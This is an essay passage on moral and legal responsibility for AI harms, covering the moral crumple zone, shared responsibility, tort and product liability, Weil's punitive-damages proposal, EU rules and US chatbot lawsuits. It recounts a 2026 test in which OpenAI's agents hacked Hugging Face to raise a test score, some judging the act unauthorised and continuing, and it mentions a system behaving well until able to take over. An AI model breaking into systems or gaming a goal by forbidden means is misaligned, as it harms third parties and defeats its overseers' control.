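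Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, discusses engineering disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He argues that people wrongly assign full responsibility to individuals, or to companies treated as individuals, when many people contributed to the action and none had full control or knowledge. This is a good reason not to look for a single culprit, but a weaker excuse for a company, because a company decides how its teams share information. If no individual at OpenAI knew enough to stop the tests, that may be because OpenAI had organised itself badly.

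People can also agree in advance to take responsibility for a shared system. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes this for medical AI whose workings nobody can fully explain. Those involved would voluntarily take on some responsibility for errors, even errors for which they were not strictly to blame. For example, a hospital and the developer of its dose-checking assistant could agree that the hospital would explain any mistake to the patient and the developer would investigate it within a week, so that neither could leave the patient to the other.

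### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes one person gets too much of the blame for a harm, rather than the blame getting lost among the many people involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

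In 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although its engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the dull job of monitoring a machine that rarely required intervention, which people do badly.

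The OpenAI staff on call on 27 June were the people closest to the incident. They made what turned out to be a bad decision, but they had not chosen the test or its weakened safeguards, and the company admits that its rules for escalating concerns needed to be clearer. It would be unfair to blame them for choices other people made. OpenAI has not publicly done so, and its account focuses on procedures.

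### Young's shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that have no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her work. Her landlord, the letting agents and her employer all behave decently and obey the law, yet she may end up homeless. Young held that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people meet it by organising together. Those who have more power over the structure, or benefit more from it, bear more of the responsibility.

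The July attack has a structural side. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's spokesman complained that California had singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On Young's account, responsibility for changing these conditions would extend to rival companies, investors who reward speed, governments that rely on voluntary promises and, to a very small degree, people who pay for chatbots.

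However, OpenAI could not use this as a defence. Young wanted shared responsibility to supplement ordinary blame for identifiable wrongs, not replace it, and OpenAI alone resumed the tests on 7 July. Rohin Shah worries that the word "structural" suggests no particular organisation did wrong. His worry applies to people who adopt Young's idea of shared responsibility but leave out ordinary blame.

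Martha Nussbaum raised a different objection in her foreword to the book. Young was reluctant to blame people who had failed to meet their shared responsibility, but Nussbaum argued that if they had a duty to act and let time pass without doing so, they are guilty of that failure. This seems right, and it connects the two kinds of responsibility this discussion began with. A company that had breached no duty by May could have breached one by July if it left a known danger alone.

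### Does safety belong to the model or to its use?

Deciding who failed to make an AI system safe requires knowing what had to be safe. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that people were wrong to look for safety in the model itself. For example, an email asking someone to reset a password may come from a bank or a thief, and the model that drafts it may have no information that distinguishes the two. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse with "trying to make a computer that can’t be used for bad things". In their view, the assumption that safety lies in the model explains why companies spend so much on attacking their own models before release, and why policymakers look for a threshold of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous.

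Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, made a similar argument during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* he wrote that it makes no sense to call a laptop safe or unsafe, because its safety depends on how somebody uses it. He thought the same of AI, and preferred the term "responsible AI" because it reminds people of their duty not to build harmful applications.

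If safety depends on how a model is used, most of the duties fall on deployers, such as a hospital that adopts the model or a firm that builds a product on it, whereas if safety is a property of the model itself, most fall on the developer. Developers and deployers therefore each have an interest in the view that assigns the duties to the other.

Ng accepts that some things are unsafe however carefully people use them, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. A model that drafts emails is like the laptop, since a person has to choose the harmful use. OpenAI's agents are more like the aeroplane, because nobody asked them to attack another company. Loss of control, one of the concerns raised at the Bletchley summit that Ng dismissed as "science-fiction AI fears", has since happened in a test.

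OpenAI's findings support both sides. It reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the model itself had not changed. But OpenAI also found that the tendency had grown during training, so some of the danger was in the model and would remain in any copy run without these protections.

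*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly concludes that some precautions belong in the model and others in the wider system or the setting where people use it. Each party can then be responsible for the precautions it is able to take. The developer of the hospitals' dose checker can train it to warn pharmacists when a patient's record has no kidney test, but only the hospital can order the test. The dispute doesn't affect who is responsible for the July attack, because OpenAI both trained and ran the model and so had both sets of duties.

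### Does talk of "rogue AI" hide the people responsible?

News coverage in July often used the word "rogue". DW's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) also quotes Altman calling the attack "a significant security incident". NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that, according to OpenAI, two of its models "were responsible". A critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* took the message to be that the company was not to blame because the model was.

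Nguyen and colleagues think such language could ruin the official investigations. If investigators begin by asking why the agents misbehaved, they will be drawn into a debate about a new and mysterious technology, as the company would like. Asking who set the goals, relaxed the rules and resumed the tests will instead lead them to ordinary management failures. The agents could then become a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for the whole company. This stretches Elish's idea, which was about people, and the agents have no reputation or career to lose.

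The word "rogue" is also inaccurate. A rogue employee pursues his own goals, but Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set for them, a high score on a test. They used means OpenAI had forbidden.

Even so, Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they say that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, some agents described the attack as probably unauthorised and carried on, while others called it unethical and refused to join. A manager who wants to prevent a repetition needs to know why the agents acted differently, and records of human decisions will not explain that. "Misaligned" is a useful word here because it describes a defect, as "the brakes failed" does. Using it does not excuse a company that failed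 to check its system, just as a brake failure does not excuse a company that skipped the inspection.

Companies can also hide their part in a harm without calling an AI rogue. OpenAI (2026) titled its first announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title makes the two companies sound like fellow victims and omits that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A fairer title would have been "Our agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that we were not properly monitoring".

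## Legal liability as a way to make AI safer

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A court can impose it on a company without deciding which employee deserves blame, which avoids part of the dispute over the responsibility gap. Its most obvious purpose is to compensate victims, but it can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to avoid them. Most of the relevant rules belong to tort law, which covers injuries that people cause one another outside any contract.

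### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Suppose the hospitals' dose-checking assistant approves a dose that is too high for a patient with undiagnosed kidney disease, and her kidneys fail. Her lawyers could rely on several kinds of rule:

- **Negligence.** She must show that the developer or the hospital failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure injured her. She might argue that any sensible developer would have tested the assistant on patients whose records were incomplete.
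- **Product liability.** She must show that something was wrong with the product. American claims usually concern a manufacturing defect, a defective design or a failure to warn, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*. A corrupted copy of the software would be a manufacturing defect. An assistant that never asks for a kidney test might have a defective design, and its developer might have failed to warn pharmacists that it relies on old records.
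- **Strict liability.** The developer pays for the harm its product or activity causes, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

These categories overlap, because a maker's liability for a defective product may be strict or may depend on negligence.

### How the prospect of paying leads to care

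Suppose the assistant causes ten such injuries a year, and each costs $500,000 in compensation, or $5 million altogether. The developer could add a step in which the assistant asks the pharmacist for a recent kidney test. This would cost $2 million a year and prevent six of the injuries, saving $3 million in compensation.

Under strict liability, the developer adds the step because it costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Under negligence, it also adds the step, because a court would probably call it careless not to. A careful developer still pays $2 million for the remaining four injuries under strict liability, but pays nothing for them under negligence.

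The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* why the choice between the two rules matters for safety as well as for victims. An injurer who pays for every accident considers how much to do an activity, as well as how carefully to do it. Suppose a small clinic would pay $200,000 a year for an AI assistant that would cause $300,000 a year of unavoidable injuries there. A careful developer would sell it to the clinic under negligence, because the developer would not be liable for those injuries, but would not sell it under strict liability unless the clinic paid more.

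Strict liability can discourage products that do more good than harm if the developer pays for the harm and other people get the benefits. In the hospitals' trial, the assistant led to ten more missed errors among patients with undiagnosed kidney disease and 210 fewer among everyone else. A developer that paid for the ten additional missed errors and received nothing for the 210 avoided might withdraw a product that makes patients safer overall, unless hospitals valued the benefit enough to pay for it.

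### A harm too large to pay for

All of this assumes that the company can pay. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm in the coming year, and a $50 million precaution would remove the danger. The developer has $10 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that. The expected losses are:

- society: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million
- developer: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

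The precaution costs half of what it saves society but five times what it saves the developer, so a developer that considers only its own money will not take it. Economists call a company that can't pay the full award "judgment-proof". Strict liability doesn't help, because it doesn't increase the amount the developer can pay.

A developer would need at least $50 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Some technology companies have more than that, but a larger disaster would create the same problem for them. A rich company could also put its most dangerous project in a subsidiary with few assets. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, the developer would need twice as much, $100 billion.

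The developer also has no reason to limit a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. A precaution that cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion would be worth $50 million to society and nothing to the developer, which would lose its $10 billion in either case. Weil says in Noema that this makes direct liability an ineffective way to control risks too large to insure.

### When liability works better than regulation

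A regulator could instead require the precaution in advance. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. The table applies them to a biased hiring tool and to a catastrophe.

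| Consideration | Biased hiring tool | Catastrophe from an advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The vendor knows the model best, but a regulator can compare results for thousands of applicants | The developer knows the model best, but may know little about how a failure would spread through hospitals or power grids |
| Ability to pay | Usually good, since each loss is limited | Poor, since the harm may exceed the developer's assets |
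| Chance of a suit | Low for a single applicant, who seldom learns why she lost the job | Uncertain after a very large disaster, and zero after extinction |
| Administrative cost | High if thousands of people sue separately, lower with a class action or a routine audit | High for inspections every year, but small beside an expected loss of $100 million |

Suppose a biased hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 women, who each lose $2,000. The vendor could easily pay the full $10 million. But if only one woman in 50 discovers the bias and wins her case, the vendor expects to pay $200,000 and would not spend $1 million to fix the tool. A duty to keep records and test the tool's results could solve this by making successful suits more likely. Better evidence would not help if a catastrophe left the company unable to pay for the damage.

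The main reason not to rely entirely on regulation is that regulators may not know which precautions are worthwhile. They may require an expensive one that does little, or overlook a cheap one that only the company's engineers know about. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators know too little and injurers might escape a suit or be unable to pay in full. Using both is generally better.

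For example, suppose one developer ought to spend $20 million on precautions and another, whose system is less dangerous, only $5 million. A regulator who can't tell them apart could require both to spend at least $5 million. The threat of liability might then persuade the first developer to spend the other $15 million, provided it could pay for the harm it might cause.

### Weil's proposal for near-catastrophes

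Weil thinks liability can be adapted to cover much larger risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes a new use for punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the risk of the catastrophe. The developer would then pay before any catastrophe happened, since a catastrophe could leave it without money or leave no courts to collect the damages.

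In the earlier example, the developer could pay only $10 billion of the possible $100 billion. The expected harm that it would never pay for is therefore:

0.001 × $90 billion = $90 million

Suppose the same fault also has a one in ten chance each year of causing a minor incident with $2 million of damage. If a court added $900 million to the compensation for each such incident, the developer would expect to pay:

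(0.1 × $902 million) + (0.001 × $10 billion) = $100.2 million

This is the full expected cost to society, including the minor incidents. If the $50 million precaution prevents both kinds of harm, the developer now has good reason to pay for it.

The calculation depends on minor incidents being fairly common. If one happened only once in 200 years, the punitive award would have to be $18 billion, which the developer could not pay either. Weil accepts this limit in a post about the framework, where he says that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A system that behaved perfectly until it could take over would cause no smaller incidents for courts to punish.

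Companies might also prevent the small incidents without removing the larger danger. In the example, a $5 million filter that stopped every minor incident would save the developer $90.2 million a year in expected payments. The developer would then again risk only $10 million from the catastrophe and have no reason to buy the repair that addresses it. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could be a problem. He wants the award to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a company pays most when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large one.

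That would stop courts from punishing companies for incidents that are weak evidence of catastrophic risk. But the company with the filter may never cause an incident, so no court would be able to apply the formula. The proposal works best when repairing the underlying fault costs less than hiding it.

Judges would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If a court thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the award would fall from $900 million to $9 million. Experts' estimates of the risks of advanced AI differ by more than a factor of 100. Weil could answer that regulators have to guess too, though a regulator can require a sensible precaution without calculating an exact probability.

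American law is another obstacle. Weil says that it currently requires provable negligence in these cases and greatly limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in the example is 450 times the compensation. Legislators could change many of the rules on damages, but they can't override a constitutional limit with a statute.

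The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might be the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, since OpenAI's agents caused limited damage but more capable systems could do much worse in the same way. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue, and a victim who makes no claim can't receive punitive damages. A public authority may still bring its own case, as California has.

Some dangerous conduct never leads to a claim a court could assess. Weil observes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that one laboratory's progress may lead its rivals to move faster and take less care. He doesn't think courts could or should make the first laboratory pay for what the others then do.

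### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage required as their models gained potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the law required the developer in the example to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year, plus the insurer's costs. The developer would take the $50 million precaution if doing so cut the premium to almost nothing. The insurer would also have a reason to send inspectors.

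Liability insurance only encourages developers to be careful if the insurer can judge the risk. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and a model's abilities may change with the next update. An insurer that can't see which developers are careful has to charge them all much the same. Insurance could then make safety worse, because a developer with full cover has less to lose from an accident.

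Insurers have limited assets too. An insurer that sold $100 billion of cover but held only $20 billion in assets would have the same problem as the developer. Governments could share the risk with insurers or pay for losses above a certain amount, but taxpayers would then bear the most important part of the risk. American nuclear law is a partial precedent. Reactor operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, but Congress also capped their liability.

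An insurance requirement could still be useful if no insurer would sell coverage at a price the developer could afford. The developer would have to make the system safer, find other guarantees or not use it. But an insurer might refuse only because it had no data, and the rule would then stop safe systems along with dangerous ones.

### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date. The 1985 directive still covers products already on the market by then. Each member state must put the new rules into national law.

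The new directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it can be liable as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

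The patient injured by the dose checker would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But the directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results.
2. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
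3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in normal use.
4. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence makes the directive less strict than it appears, particularly for models whose workings nobody fully understands. But the developer's own ignorance is not enough, and researchers have known about problems such as reward hacking for a decade. Member states may remove the defence for certain categories of product.

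The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A chatbot user could therefore have a claim for diagnosed depression, but not for increased loneliness alone. The directive does not cover discrimination, such as that caused by the biased hiring tool. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would also be excluded.

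A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped the rejected job applicant. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, including some claims about discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant must now rely on national law and existing equality law, which eases the burden of proof once she has evidence that suggests discrimination. She may still struggle to get that evidence from the employer or the vendor.

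### Chatbot cases in the United States

American courts are developing rules on AI liability case by case, and many of the cases concern self-harm. Families' allegations, judges' decisions and companies' settlements need to be kept distinct.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had designed its Character.AI chatbots to seem human and keep children engaged, and that one had presented itself to her son as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. No trial has tested these allegations.

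On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She decided that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check could count as a design defect, while an offensive opinion could count as expression. The distinction will be hard to apply to a claim that the company designed a chatbot to encourage dependence, because the design works through what the chatbot writes.

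Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed claims against Google to continue and dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

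No court will decide those questions in Garcia's case unless the settlement fails. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, Dawn reported. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement sets no precedent, though it may spare a family years of litigation. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks these settlements could prevent clear rulings on when AI companies are liable for what their models produce, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026).

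In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm, to the extent that anything "caused" it, to his misuse of ChatGPT. Manufacturers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee, so the case may depend on whether OpenAI should have expected a distressed teenager to confide in its chatbot.

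In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Some of the families argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). That argument will be difficult if they have to prove that someone at the company acted deliberately, which they would not have to do for a claim about defective design.

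OpenAI is also fighting suits over violence against other people. One concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Mathur-Ashton reported on 25 November 2026 that the company had asked a federal court to dismiss the victims' amended claims.

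On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI under consumer law, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also object to the collection of children's data, and that Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents. An attorney general who proves that a company misled customers generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a family's case.

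### Proposals to limit or extend liability

Technology companies worry that many suits in different states will produce large and inconsistent awards. After the Garcia ruling, Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry. Republicans in Congress were then proposing a moratorium on state AI laws, but he was unsure whether it would prevent this, because its effect depended on the final wording. The Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 to 1.

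Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. The act might move liability for the dose checker from the developer to the hospital. This makes sense if the hospital has enough information to use the dose checker safely, but not if only the developer could find the fault.

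In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. Garcia had asked Congress that month to protect state product liability law as well. Since January 2026, defendants in California civil cases have not been able to avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

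### Can liability replace regulation?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation of advanced AI arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for others without having to pay for them. Liability also leaves developers free to choose the best precaution and gives them a reason to keep looking for better ones, while a company that follows a regulator's rule may do no more than the rule requires.

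Weil's argument is convincing for harms that victims can prove and a company can afford to compensate, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe. His punitive damages depend on small incidents that reveal the danger and judges who can estimate it, and compulsory insurance depends on an insurer able to cover the loss. A rule requiring the $50 million precaution would depend on none of these. The regulator would have to know that the precaution worked, which is also a lot to ask, but could act before an accident happened.

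Regulation and liability can also make each other more effective. The state safety laws that require incident reports may give victims evidence they would not otherwise find. Under the European directive, a breach of a safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. Lawsuits can in turn uncover internal documents that show regulators what to look for. Liability should therefore supplement safety regulation, particularly for everyday harms, but not replace it for harms too large for any company to pay for.

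Even a company with unlimited money could not repair every harm. After an extinction, there would be nobody to pay. A payment can cover the costs of a patient's kidney failure without restoring her health, and a licence fee would not give the muralist back the chance to refuse the use of her work. Garcia told the senators that Character Technologies had not let her see her son's last messages because it claimed them as trade secrets. She asked Congress to stop companies from withholding children's data from their parents in this way.
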